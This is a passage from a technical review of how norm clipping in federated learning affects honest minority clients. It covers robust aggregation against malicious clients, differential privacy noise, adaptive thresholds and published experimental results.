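The comparison changes when clients take many local steps. If each client trains all the way to its own best value, plain averaging settles at the mean of the three, 13/9, which is far from the optimum. It gives too much weight to the client at 4, whose loss is the flattest and so rises least as the model moves away from that client's best value. Clipping at 1 improves the result by shortening that client's update, so training settles at 2/3. Whether clipping harms or helps therefore depends partly on how the clients train. In the two-group example it can only harm, because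 both groups' losses are equally steep.

For general models, Zhang and colleagues bound the average squared gradient over a training run, with each round weighted by its average clipping factor. Some terms in their bound are the usual ones for federated averaging, and one comes from privacy noise. The main term due to clipping is 4G² times the average, over clients and rounds, of

|α_i − α̃_i| + |α̃_i − ᾱ|

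Here G is the maximum gradient length. α_i is the factor that multiplies client i's actual update, α̃_i is the factor that would multiply its expected update, in which small-batch noise averages out, and ᾱ is the average of α̃_i over all clients.

The difference between α_i and α̃_i comes from training on small random batches, and it disappears when clients compute exact gradients on all their data. The difference between α̃_i and ᾱ comes from unequal update lengths across clients, and exact gradients do not remove it. It is zero if all the expected updates have the same length, even if they all exceed the threshold. The proportion of clipped updates is therefore a poor measure of the harm, because clipping every client by the same factor only slows training, while clipping a tenth of them by a factor of five changes the model that training converges to.

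The bound depends on the right quantity but greatly overstates the harm. In the two-group example with τ = 2, the clipping factors are 1 for the majority and 0.2 for the minority, and their mean absolute deviation is 0.14. Even with the smallest possible G, 9.78, the clipping term is about 55, roughly a hundred times the quantity it bounds, which is about 0.56.

Its assumptions are also open to criticism. Khirirat and colleagues question the need for clipping if the gradients are already bounded, and they point out that even simple quadratic losses violate this assumption. The three-client problem above violates it too, unless x is confined to a bounded range. *First Provable Guarantees for Practical Private FL* (2025) argues more broadly that such assumptions often fail for real clients and obscure the bias from clipping. Islamov and colleagues note in their survey of earlier results that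 other analyses avoid the problem by assuming that τ exceeds the length of every vector the clients send. Under that assumption, clipping never changes any of the vectors.

Two 2026 analyses that account for active clipping find a similar error that persists throughout training. *Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy* (2026) includes one term for how much the clipping bias varies between clients and another for an error floor that falls as the threshold rises. In *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Xu, Zhang and Huang (2026) compare the factor by which clipping scales each training example's gradient with the factor it would apply to the overall gradient if the server could clip that instead. The difference, which they call the clipping gap, leaves an error in their bound however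 long training continues.

### Errors of length and errors of direction

Clipping can point the average update in the wrong direction as well as shorten it, and a larger server learning rate corrects only the length. In the two-group example with τ = 2, the honest average update at x = 0.5 is +0.5, but after clipping it is −0.25. For any x between 0.22 and 1, the clipped average points away from the optimum.

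Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues separated the two errors in an experiment in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022). They studied clipping each training example's gradient in private training, so their minorities are groups of examples rather than clients, but the averaging arithmetic is the same. They reduced the number of eights in a handwritten digit dataset and trained two models without privacy noise. One model took steps in the correct direction but with the length that clipping would have given them. The other took steps of the correct length in the clipped direction.

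| Error | Accuracy on twos | Accuracy on eights | Loss on eights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 99.0% | 93.5% | 0.005 |
| Direction only | 96.8% | 84.1% | 0.518 |

Accuracy was lower with the direction error than with the length error, by 9.4 percentage points on the rare eights and 2.2 points on the twos. Esipova and colleagues explain that direction errors accumulate because clipping shortens the same groups' gradients step after step. Random noise, by contrast, tends to cancel out over time.

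They also derive a first-order approximation of the harm to each group in one step. The harm from changing the step's direction is proportional to the inner product of the group's own gradient with the difference between the step in the correct direction and the step in the changed direction. Earlier work had attributed the harm mainly to large gradients. In this formula, large gradients increase the harm from a change in direction, but a group with large gradients suffers no extra harm from misalignment if the direction stays the same.

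Multiplying every gradient by the same factor preserves the direction. Esipova and colleagues tested a version that multiplies gradients with norms up to a high limit Z by τ/Z and shortens longer ones to τ. In full private training, with eights making up about 1% of the data, it raised accuracy on eights from 26% to 66%, compared with 84% without privacy.

As a defence against malicious clients, however, this method is the same as clipping at Z and then multiplying the server's learning rate by τ/Z. Uniform scaling restores the honest minority's influence only by restoring the attackers' influence too. In the two-group example, the model would settle at Z/9 if the 10% were hostile. If they were honest, it would also settle at Z/9 for any Z up to 9, and at the optimum, 1, for any higher Z.

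### Testing the argument

The case against a tight threshold depends on three premises:

- Minority data produce longer updates than majority data.
- The majority's update lengths determine the threshold.
- Clipping depends only on length and not on the client's intentions.

Suppose there are two groups of clients, and everyone within a group sends the same update. Once plain averaging has converged, the updates sum to zero, so the minority's share times the length of its updates equals the majority's share times the length of its updates. A 10% minority therefore sends updates nine times as long as the majority's, and a 1% minority sends updates 99 times as long, so clipping would hurt the smallest groups most.

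A tight threshold suppresses the minority only once training has settled. If the two-group model starts at x = 20, the majority's updates have length 20 and the minority's only 10, so a tight threshold at first favours the minority. Variation within groups also weakens the effect. Suppose every update also contains a random part of length 20, perpendicular to the direction on which the groups disagree. At x = 1, the lengths become about 20.0 and 21.9 instead of 1 and 9. Clipping at 10 would reduce the minority's weight relative to the majority's by only about 9%.

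Some networks seem to produce updates of more similar length. Zhang and colleagues plotted the updates of two image classifiers and found that lengths varied less for ResNet-18 than for the older AlexNet. Clipping also reduced accuracy less for ResNet-18, as their theory predicts. But they divided the data so that clients were unusual in similar ways. In the handwriting test, for instance, each client had many examples of two digits and a few of the other eight. The clients' data differed, but there was no distinct minority, so the similar lengths do not show that a small group with rare data would send updates of ordinary length.

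An unusual client isn't necessarily a small one. Malkani found that most robust rules, including centred clipping, discounted participants according to the distance of their updates, not their size. In the heart data, the most distant updates came from the smallest hospital, which had 30 patients in training. In the skin data, the largest centre lost the most influence, although it held more than half of the images. With only four or six participants, these correlations are rough, but they show that clipping doesn't always hurt the smallest client.

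The amount of data a client has affects the length of its update in two opposite ways. Having less data tends to lengthen the update by adding random error. Zhao and colleagues note that the random error in a client's gradient shrinks roughly with the square root of its number of examples, so an honest client with 25 examples has about twice the error of one with 100. But having less data also shortens the update, because the client takes fewer local steps if all clients make the same number of passes over their data. On the minority's loss, at x = 1 and with a learning rate of 0.1, five local steps give an update of length 3.7 and 25 steps give one of 8.4. At τ = 4, clipping would leave the first client's update alone and cut the second's by about half, although the same model is best for both. The first client still has little influence, but this is because it takes few steps, not because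 of the threshold.

The operator chooses whether the majority's update lengths determine the threshold. Zhang and colleagues set τ to half the average length they had measured in a run without clipping. In the two-group example, the average length is 1.8 once such a run has settled, so τ would be 0.9 and the clipped model would settle at 0.1. Malkani started from the median distance of honest updates from the previous aggregate. In the same example, setting τ to the median length at the unclipped optimum would give τ = 1, and the model would settle at 0.11.

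A server that reset the threshold to the median update length in every round would do worse. As the model approached the majority's target, the majority's updates would shrink and so would the threshold, and the model would end up at 0. In real training, random variation would probably keep the median from falling that far.

An operator could instead set τ = 9, which would leave every honest update unclipped. But it would need to know how long the minority's updates are, and attackers can make a high threshold look justified by sending updates of the same length. An independent upper bound on the number of attackers helps more than a better statistic of the lengths, because the operator can use it to estimate how much harm attackers could do under a high threshold.

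Norm clipping takes no account of a client's intentions, because its formula uses only the update's length. More elaborate rules would not fully solve the problem, since an attacker can send exactly what an honest minority client would send. Zhao and colleagues make the related point that when a client has little data, a distant update is weak evidence that the client is malicious.

Applying the same threshold to every client still favours the attacker, who can avoid clipping by sending an update of exactly length τ. In the two-group example, clipping at τ = 2 shortens an honest minority client's update by four fifths.

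## Measured effects on minority clients

Few experiments have measured how much clipping reduces accuracy for honest minority clients. Most of the evidence comes from privacy research, where training adds random noise after clipping, and the noise can also harm small groups. Studies that clipped without adding noise found losses from almost nothing to several percentage points. The largest reported losses all come from studies that combined clipping with noise.

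### How differential privacy combines clipping and noise

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one participant from the trained model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one participant's data, and let A be a training procedure with some randomness in it. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

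Here δ is the small probability that the privacy guarantee fails, not the fraction of clients that are malicious. With ε = 2, one participant's data can make a result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ.

To protect the privacy of whole clients, the usual method clips every update to length at most τ, sums the clipped updates, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation zτ to each coordinate of the sum. The multiplier z depends on the privacy target. Without clipping, one client could change the sum by any amount, and no fixed level of noise would hide it. Since the noise is proportional to τ, halving the threshold halves the noise at the same level of privacy. Privacy therefore gives operators a reason to set a tight threshold even if they expect no attackers.

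Comparing ordinary training with private training measures the combined effect of clipping and noise, so isolating the effect of clipping requires a run with clipping and no noise. Comparisons that use weak differential privacy, which Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested in 2019, have the same problem because it combines clipping with light noise.

### Image classifiers with clipping alone

Zhang and colleagues ran such a test in 2021. They set τ to half the average update length from an unclipped run and kept all other settings unchanged. The table shows accuracy without clipping and the percentage points lost to clipping.

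| Network and data | Similar clients | Lost to clipping | Unequal clients | Lost to clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, handwritten digits | 98.20% | 0.19 | 95.60% | 3.60 |
| AlexNet, photos | 66.01% | 4.83 | 57.14% | 7.30 |
| ResNet-18, handwritten digits | 99.61% | 0.02 | 95.43% | 0.10 |
| ResNet-18, photos | 76.36% | 0.53 | 59.46% | 1.55 |

On handwritten digits, unequal data increased the accuracy lost to clipping by 3.4 points for AlexNet and by less than 0.1 for ResNet-18. The photo results are weak evidence about heterogeneity because, as the paper describes the split, each "unequal" client had 50 photos instead of 500, but still the same number from every class. The larger accuracy losses for these clients probably reflect their smaller datasets.

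Even the 3.6-point loss may overstate the lasting harm. The threshold was half the average update length, so it cut an average update in half, but the clipped run used the same learning rates and number of rounds as the unclipped one. Some of the loss could therefore come from slower training, which a higher server learning rate might have corrected.

These are also overall accuracies. If accuracy fell from 95% to 60% for a 10% minority of clients and stayed the same for everyone else, overall accuracy would drop by 3.5 points, just as it would if every client lost 3.5 points. The digit clients included no distinct minority.

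A larger test by Zhang and colleagues examined the effects of clipping and noise separately. In each round, 80 of the 1,920 clients took part. Clients held unequal data for the digits and similar data for the photos.

| Data | Network | Parameters | Points lost to clipping | Further points lost to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Two-layer network | 159,000 | 1.84 | 0.29 |
| Digits | AlexNet | 3.3 million | 1.47 | 0.16 |
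| Digits | MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | 0.35 | 1.62 |
| Digits | ResNet-18 | 11.1 million | −0.15 | 3.76 |
| Photos | Two-layer network | 616,000 | 7.39 | 0.90 |
| Photos | AlexNet | 3.3 million | 4.83 | −0.18 |
| Photos | ResNet-18 | 11.1 million | 0.53 | 5.15 |

The networks with the smallest losses from clipping had the largest losses from noise. On photos, AlexNet lost 4.7 points in total under private training and ResNet-18 lost 5.7, but nearly all of AlexNet's loss came from clipping and nearly all of ResNet-18's came from noise. (The digit test with ResNet-18 used a weaker privacy target, ε = 5 instead of 1.5, and so needed less noise.) The loss from clipping therefore can't be estimated from a study that reports only the total.

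### Gaps between groups with clipping alone

The clearest evidence that clipping harms some groups more than others comes from Rodríguez-Gálvez, Granqvist and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Fairness in Private Federated Learning*. They altered images of handwritten digits so that each looked like black pen on white paper, blue pen on white paper, or white chalk on a blackboard. Each selected client sent one gradient computed on its own data, and clipping applied to the whole gradient.

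The gap is the largest difference between accuracy on all test data and accuracy on any one group. No group can score above 100%, so a gap this large must come from a group that scored below the overall accuracy. Subtracting the gap from the overall accuracy gives the worst group's accuracy.

| Training | Overall accuracy | Gap | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping or noise | 96.0% | 13.4 | 82.6% |
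| Clipping only | 94.6% | 16.6 | 78.0% |
| Clipping and noise | 80.7% | 40.9 | 39.8% |
| Clipping and noise, for 100 times as many users | 95.1% | 15.7 | 79.4% |

The worst group lost 4.6 points from clipping alone, about three times the overall loss of 1.4. However, the unclipped model already had a gap of 13.4 points, which is most of the gap seen with clipping.

The third row looks far worse because there were only about 4,000 users, and hiding one user among so few takes a lot of noise. For the last row, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues calculated the noise as if there were 100 times as many users and drew 2,000 per round instead of 100. The gap was then slightly smaller than with clipping alone. In a large deployment, noise may therefore add little to the harm from clipping.

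The second test used census records, with a yes-or-no prediction for each person. The gap is the difference between how often the model wrongly answers "no" for one group and how often it does so for everyone. It was 7.1 points when one computer held all the data, 12.1 with federated training, and 16.9 with clipping. Clipping widened the gap about as much as the move to federated training had. It lowered overall accuracy by only 0.7 points, from 85.1% to 84.4%, so an operator who watched only accuracy could easily have missed the wider gap. With both clipping and noise, the gap was 14.8 points, but that run drew 1,000 users per round instead of 200.

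The paper gives one result with clipping per dataset, so it does not show how the gap changes as the threshold falls. It also reports accuracy for groups of records, not for individual clients.

### Hospitals under centred clipping

Malkani's hospital experiments come closer to measuring effects on individual clients. Centred clipping reduced the influence of the most atypical participant by 13% to 36%, but this had little effect on accuracy for the worst-served participant. The table gives averages over 20 runs with equal weights, no noise and no attackers.

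| Data and measure | Plain average | Centred clipping | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, accuracy | 66.6 | 70.7 | 65.8 |
| Breast cancer, ranking of patients by risk | 64.3 | 64.3 | 64.4 |
| Skin lesions, accuracy averaged over classes | 43.8 | 43.5 | 37.8 |

Centred clipping lowered the worst participant's result by at most 0.3 points, and raised it by 4.1 on the heart data. When the server weighted hospitals by size, however, clipping lowered the worst result on the heart data by 1.4 points. The geometric median, which clipping approaches as its threshold τ falls towards zero, lowered the worst skin centre's result by 6 points. These results fit the theory that a moderate threshold does much less harm than a very tight one.

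Clipping does not necessarily affect the worst-served hospital most. On the heart data, clipping reduced Switzerland's influence the most, but Hungary had the lowest accuracy under the plain average. Switzerland also had only 16 test patients, so any test result for it would be imprecise. Malkani checked the thresholds on validation data, which would tend to rule out settings that badly hurt average accuracy. The models were linear, so the results may not carry over to deep networks.

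The same experiments show that an attack can hurt the worst-served participant more than clipping does. Averaged over several attacks and all choices of attacker, making one of the six skin centres malicious lowered the worst honest centre's score from 45.5% to 38.5% under plain averaging, but only from 45.3% to 45.1% under centred clipping. With two malicious centres, the score fell by 10 points under plain averaging and 2.8 points under centred clipping. One attacker in six is a very high malicious fraction for a phone network, but it is the lowest nonzero fraction possible in a consortium of six hospitals.

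### How often clipping affects honest clients

*Fairis* (2026) set its clipping threshold at the 90th percentile of honest update lengths in a trial run without attackers, which should leave about 10% of updates above it. In the main experiments, clipping shortened between 9.0% and 30.6% of honest updates, depending on the aggregation rule, with a median of 12.5%. The paper concludes that this constrains honest training "only mildly".

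The share of clipped updates is a poor measure of harm. A threshold at the 90th percentile probably does little harm if it clips a different tenth of the clients each round, but it could clip the same 10% minority every time.

### Rare digits with clipping and noise

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) reports the best-known result on privacy and small groups. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reduced the number of eights in a collection of handwritten digits from 5,851 to 500, leaving about 6,000 of each other digit. They then trained models with clipping alone, with added noise alone, and with both. As in most of their experiments, they trained on a single computer and applied clipping to the gradient of each training example, so the minority was a group of examples rather than clients.

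| Training | Accuracy on eights |
|---|---|
| Neither | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise | 77% |

Clipping alone lowered accuracy on the rare digit by 4 points, noise alone lowered it by 4, and the two together lowered it by 20. More than half of the combined drop came from the interaction between clipping and noise. Accuracy on twos, one of the common digits, fell only from 99% to 98%.

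Gradient lengths help explain the interaction between clipping and noise. With noise but no clipping, the gradients for eights stayed long enough (over 20) to outweigh the noise. With clipping but no noise, the short gradients could still slowly adjust the parts of the model that other digits did not affect. With both, the average gradient length for eights, measured before clipping, rose to 170 and was still 110 after 60 passes through the data, so the model was still far from learning them.

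By a rough calculation, the clipped signal from the eights was far weaker than the noise. With a threshold of 1, the two or three eights in a batch of 256 images could add a vector of length 3 at most. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.8 in each of 431,000 coordinates, for a total length of about 525. The signal builds up over many steps as the noise partly cancels, but a signal this weak needs a great many steps. Training for longer didn't close the gap, and every additional step uses up some of the privacy budget.

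*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) repeated the experiment with unbalanced digits and found a larger difference. Accuracy fell by 68 points on the rare digit and by 7 on the common ones. On two census datasets, however, private training did not always reduce accuracy more for the minority group. Being a small group is evidently not enough to cause a large loss. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's own test on wildlife photos, the private model still recognised reptiles well, although they were relatively rare in the training data.

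### Reddit users with different vocabularies

The same paper compares accuracy across clients in a federated experiment that clipped whole client updates. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users, with 100 users per round. The private versions clipped updates to a maximum norm of 10 or 8 and added noise. They needed two to three times as many training rounds as the ordinary model but reached a similar overall accuracy of just over 18%.

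The private model did worse than the ordinary model for users with moderately large vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about as well for users with the largest vocabularies, and much better for those with the smallest. The last result is partly an artefact, because many of these users wrote mostly emojis and symbols, which preprocessing had replaced with a single placeholder that was trivial to predict.

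Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute the shift towards common words to the length of the updates. Early in training, they suggest, simple posts produce short updates that point in similar directions and are not clipped, while complex posts produce long updates that clipping shortens. This is plausible, but it predicts the greatest loss for the largest vocabularies, where the private model matched the ordinary one. The test also has no run with clipping alone. At a threshold of 10, the average of the clipped updates had a length of at most 10, compared with about 3.2 for the noise in each round, so noise could account for much of the difference.

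### Weak differential privacy and the Census gap

*Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* (Rance and Svoboda, 2025) contains the largest reported group gap for a clipping-based defence. It compares that defence, weak differential privacy, with Krum and the trimmed mean. One task used census records divided among ten clients, all of whom took part in every round. The table shows overall accuracy without an attack and how much each defence widened the accuracy gap between common and uncommon records.

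| Defence | Overall accuracy | Median growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.81% | – |
| Krum | 84.82% | 0.53 |
| Trimmed mean | 84.83% | 1.95 |
| Weak differential privacy | 75.66% | 51.72 |

In these results, clipping with noise was far worse for uncommon records than two rules that discard updates or parts of them. However, this comparison is weak evidence about clipping for three reasons.

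The defence adds noise as well as clipping updates, and the paper reports no run with clipping alone. The clients' data were also i.i.d., so there were uncommon records but no minority clients. Ten clients with the same mixture of data should send updates of similar length, so clipping would mainly slow training.

Third, the defended model was poor overall. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About 76.4% of people in the standard test set do not, so answering "no" for everyone would be more accurate than the defended model, which scored 75.66%. The wide gap probably arose because the model had learned very little, and a better choice of threshold and noise might have avoided it. On photos, accuracy was slightly higher with the same defence than without it (93.6% against 92.7%), but on Reddit posts the defence cut accuracy from 18.1% to 8.6%.

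Rance and Svoboda also ran a small test with a real minority client. Six clients learned the logical OR of two inputs, and only one client had examples of the input (0, 1). Without a defence, the model learned the whole function. Both Krum and the trimmed mean treated the unusual client as malicious, and accuracy on its data fell to 50%. The test did not include norm clipping, so it does not show directly whether shortening an unusual update does less harm than rejecting it.

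### An attack that creates unfairness

An attacker can also aim to harm a minority directly. Rance and Svoboda propose an attack in which a malicious client tries to make the model accurate on some data and inaccurate on the rest. Their example is a drug company that joins a shared project and lowers the model's accuracy on competitors' drugs.

The attacker first trains a model x that behaves as it wants. It then trains a second model w on ordinary data, as a prediction of what the honest clients will send. With n clients of equal size, it submits the parameters

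n·x − (n − 1)·w

If the prediction is good, the honest models cancel out when the server averages, and the result is close to x. The older attack, which multiplies the malicious update, works only when honest updates are small. They are not small here, because honest clients' training keeps pushing against the damage to the model.

The next table shows how much the attack widened the accuracy gap between the favoured data and the rest.

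| Task | No defence | Weak differential privacy | Krum | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 53.44 | 2.23 | −1.72 | 1.82 |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 85.24 | 85.29 | 6.26 | 6.28 |
| Reddit | 118.94 | 108.39 | −0.16 | 0.19 |

Weak differential privacy did not stop the attack on photos or Reddit posts at any setting that Rance and Svoboda tried. Overall accuracy on photos fell to 17.6% with the defence and 17.9% without it. The small increase on the Census data is hardly a success, since the defended model was already about as inaccurate as a constant answer. (The Reddit figures exceed 100, which a difference between two accuracies can do only if the gap originally ran the other way, so their exact size deserves some caution.)

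This failure is surprising because the attack depends on a long update and clipping limits length. Rance and Svoboda say it is hard to explain. The attacker's share of clients may be one reason. The attacker was one of ten clients (10%) on the first two tasks and one of 100 (1%) on Reddit, and it took part in every round, so it could send a malicious update each time. Both shares are far above what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. Krum and the trimmed mean limited the gap, but accuracy on photos still fell from about 92% to 63% under attack.

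### Rare attacks in network traffic

Some recent work on privacy and robustness provides little evidence about norm clipping of client updates because it uses different methods. In *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a cyberattack detector on network traffic records. Each client clipped the gradient of every example and added noise during training. The server then took the coordinate-wise median of the client updates without clipping them.

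At the strictest privacy setting, ε = 1, the detector reached an F1 score of 0.738 once the learning rate was lowered to suit the noise, compared with 0.954 without privacy. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1. Before the learning rate was lowered, the score was 0.007, so most of the initial drop came from a badly chosen learning rate. This is a reason for caution about any study that adds clipping or noise without retuning the learning rate.

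After the correction, the detector still missed many rare attacks at ε = 1. It caught 52.5% of attacks in the Shellcode category and only one of the five in the Worms category. At ε = 3, it caught four or five of the worms. The detection rates at ε = 1 were similar with and without attackers, which suggests that the privacy steps caused most of the loss, although the server used the median in these runs too.

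Tory and colleagues gave all ten clients the same mixture of data, so no client was in a minority. They expect the losses to be worse when rare attacks are concentrated at a few clients. That is likely for the median, which can ignore a small group completely, but they did not test it.

### Missing measurements

Newer studies have begun to report results for the worst-served clients, but not for plain norm clipping. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, measured the accuracy of the worst 10% of clients under seven attacks. Their baselines include the trimmed mean, Krum and a method that screens updates by length, but not plain norm clipping, which shortens long updates and then averages them. With the strongest existing defence on photos, accuracy under the worst attack averaged 43.8% across all clients and 30.5% among the worst 10%.

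The same paper describes a conflict that would also affect clipping. In one approach to fairness, each client multiplies its update by a power of its current loss, which gives more influence to clients the model serves badly. A minority client would then send an even longer update, and a server that clips at a fixed τ would remove the extra length. No experiment described here measures how much of the fairness benefit would remain.

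None of these studies makes the more basic measurement of how accuracy for a distinct group of minority clients changes as the server lowers its threshold step by step, without noise. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary clipping on its own, but at only one threshold for each task. Malkani reported results by client, but for centred clipping with at most six participants. The experiment would also need to retune the server's learning rate at each threshold, to separate slower training from a change in the model's final behaviour. The handwriting collection that Caldas and colleagues divided by writer would be suitable.

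## Adaptive thresholds and other ways to lower the cost

A fixed threshold is hard to choose because update lengths differ between tasks and change during training. A server can instead compute the threshold τ from the updates it receives. It must still decide how many updates to shorten or how many attackers to expect, and that decision largely determines whether minority clients keep their influence. Other methods clip something else, give the server data of its own, or let each client depart from the shared model.

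### Thresholds that follow a quantile

The simplest adaptive threshold is the median length of the current updates. If fewer than half of the clients are attackers, they cannot push the median outside the range of honest lengths. However, clipping to the median shortens about half of the updates in every round, even when nobody attacks.

Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, describe a way to follow the median or any other quantile without collecting the lengths. Each client reports one bit, which is 1 if its update is no longer than τ. If b is the fraction of ones and γ is the target quantile, the server sets

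τ_new = τ · exp(−0.2(b − γ))

For example, with γ = 0.5 and τ = 2, if 80 of 100 clients send a one, τ falls to about 1.88. The threshold stops changing when b equals γ. Because each step multiplies τ by a factor, a poor starting value does little harm. If τ starts so low that every update exceeds it, τ grows tenfold in under 25 rounds.

The method comes from privacy research, so the server also adds noise to the count of ones. With 100 clients per round, keeping the same level of privacy then takes only 0.5% more noise on the updates.

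Andrew and colleagues tested the rule on six tasks, and on five of them clipping at the tracked median did as well as the best fixed threshold they could find afterwards. The fixed thresholds they tried ranged from 0.22 to 0.95 on one handwriting task and from 16 to 135 on a task with Stack Overflow posts, so no single default would have worked for both. In runs without noise, they also compared unclipped training with clipping at five target quantiles between 0.1 and 0.9. That is close to the missing experiment on gradually tighter thresholds, but they report only overall performance, which is weak evidence about small groups.

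The choice of γ strongly affects minority clients. In the two-group example, the best model is 0 for 90% of clients and 10 for the other 10%, and the best compromise is 1. Any γ below 0.9 has the same effect there as resetting τ to the median. The threshold shrinks with the majority's updates, by about 8% per round at γ = 0.5, until the minority has no influence left. With γ = 0.95, the threshold fluctuates around 9, the length of the minority's updates at the optimum, and the model stays close to 1.

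A high quantile is easier to attack, though. Suppose a tenth of the clients are malicious. At γ = 0.5, the threshold rises only to the 56th percentile of honest lengths if they all report a 0, and falls only to the 44th if they all report a 1. At γ = 0.95, the same attackers can raise it without limit by always reporting a 0. Then b cannot exceed 0.9, so τ grows by at least 1% per round, or tenfold every 230 rounds.

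In this example, clipping at the γ quantile protects both the model and the minority only if 1 − γ lies between the malicious share and the minority share of all clients. With 1% attackers and a 10% minority, γ = 0.95 meets that condition. If there are as many attackers as minority clients, no γ meets it.

Changing the quantile during training can reduce the bias in some settings. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) analyses quantile clipping for ordinary stochastic gradient descent, where occasional extreme gradients come from noise, not attackers. It gives an example where a fixed quantile leaves a clipping bias that never disappears, and proves that a suitable schedule of quantiles and step sizes controls the bias. In a federated system, a schedule that raised γ above 1 − δ would let attackers control the threshold as just described.

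Some attacks use updates too short for any sensible threshold to clip. In one attack from Li and colleagues' 2023 comparison of eight aggregation rules, every malicious client sends −0.5 times the honest average. With 10% attackers, this reduces a plain average to 85% of the honest one without changing its direction, but the attack reversed the result under several more elaborate rules. Li and colleagues also added automatic clipping to a rule that sorts updates into clusters, and the combination withstood most attacks when clients had similar data. When their data differed, all eight rules lost a lot of accuracy, and some failed even without attackers.

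### A second, smaller bound

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, shrink long updates more. Their server also compares each update's length with the median, but it shrinks any update above the median to the length of the shortest update in the round. It leaves the rest unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues first discard suspicious updates with a filter, then clip the rest to weaken any malicious ones that remain. They assume that malicious updates are usually longer than honest ones because attackers train towards a different goal. Clipping at the median would still leave such an update longer than many honest ones, so they shorten it further.

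Suppose eight majority clients send updates of lengths 0.2, 0.4, and so on up to 1.6, and one minority client sends an update of length 9. The median length is 1. Ordinary median clipping would cut the minority update to a ninth of its length, but the two-bound rule cuts it to 0.2, or one forty-fifth. The two-bound rule also treats updates of similar length very differently, since it leaves the majority update of length 1.0 unchanged but shrinks the one of length 1.2 to 0.2.

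An attacker who can estimate the median can avoid the smaller bound by sending an update with a norm just below the median. It can then contribute the same vectors as under ordinary median clipping, so the smaller bound adds no protection against an informed attacker and mainly hurts honest clients, who do not adjust their updates. As the formula stands, a single attacker could even erase every update above the median by sending a zero vector, which lowers that bound to zero.

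Zhang and colleagues report that the step made several filters more robust. They measured overall accuracy, backdoor success and how well the filters separated malicious from honest clients. They did not measure accuracy for each client, where harm to honest minority clients would appear.

### Adaptive robust clipping

Adaptive robust clipping, or ARC, which Allouah and colleagues propose as a replacement for fixed thresholds, ties the number of clipped updates to the number of attackers the server wants to tolerate. With n clients and up to f attackers, the server

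1. sorts the updates by length,
2. computes k = 2(f/n)(n − f), rounded down,
3. clips the k longest updates to the length of the next one, and
4. passes all n updates to a robust rule such as the trimmed mean or the geometric median.

With n = 100 clients and f = 10 attackers, k is 18. Even if all ten attackers are among the 18 clients with the longest updates, the other eight are honest. If the attackers keep their updates short, all 18 are honest, which is a fifth of the 90 honest clients.

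| f, out of 100 clients | k | Fewest honest clients among the k longest | Most, as a share of honest clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 9 | 4 | 9% |
| 10 | 18 | 8 | 20% |
| 20 | 32 | 12 | 40% |
| 40 | 48 | 8 | 80% |

These counts do not measure how much length the honest clients lose. The two-group example at the optimum has 81 majority clients with updates of length 1, nine minority clients with updates of length 9, and ten attackers. The threshold τ is the length of the 19th longest update. If the attackers send updates of length 9 or more, τ is 9 and no honest client loses anything. If they send updates of length 1, τ falls to 1 and every minority client loses eight ninths of its update. Attackers can therefore shrink the minority's updates by keeping their own short. A minority of 19 or more clients would avoid this loss, because its updates alone would keep τ at 9 or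 above.

The theory shows that ARC keeps a finite robustness coefficient, which a fixed threshold cannot do. If the rule in step 4 has coefficient κ, the combination has at most

κ + 2f/(n − 2f)

For ten attackers among 100 clients, the term ARC adds is 0.25, which raises the trimmed mean's proven coefficient from 0.84 to 1.09. Since κ is never below f/(n − 2f), ARC can at most triple κ.

The experimental results look much better than this bound suggests. Allouah and colleagues trained a photo classifier with 16 honest clients and one attacker. For each rule, they recorded the highest accuracy reached under each of five attacks and reported the lowest of those five accuracies. A smaller α means more unequal data.

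| Rule | α = 0.2, no clipping | α = 0.2, ARC | α = 0.075, no clipping | α = 0.075, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6% | 67.8% | 40.7% | 60.5% |
| Geometric median | 41.2% | 67.0% | 16.0% | 60.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.4% | 69.4% | 13.7% | 62.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 50.9% | 68.7% | 40.5% | 59.9% |

Without attackers, plain averaging reached 76.5% and 70%, so ARC recovered most but not all of the loss. Because k was only 1 in this test, ARC could shorten at most one honest update per round, and then only to the length of the next longest. The test therefore gives little evidence of how much ARC would harm honest clients when the server prepares for many attackers.

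On handwritten digits with ten honest clients, ARC helped most when the clients' data differed greatly or there were many attackers. With one attacker and α = 0.1, it raised accuracy from below 65% to just under 98%. When the clients' data differed as much as possible, accuracy rose from about 15% to above 85%. With seven attackers and smaller differences in the data, it rose from below 40% to above 80%. ARC made little difference when the clients' data were fairly similar and there were few attackers.

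### The role of a good starting model

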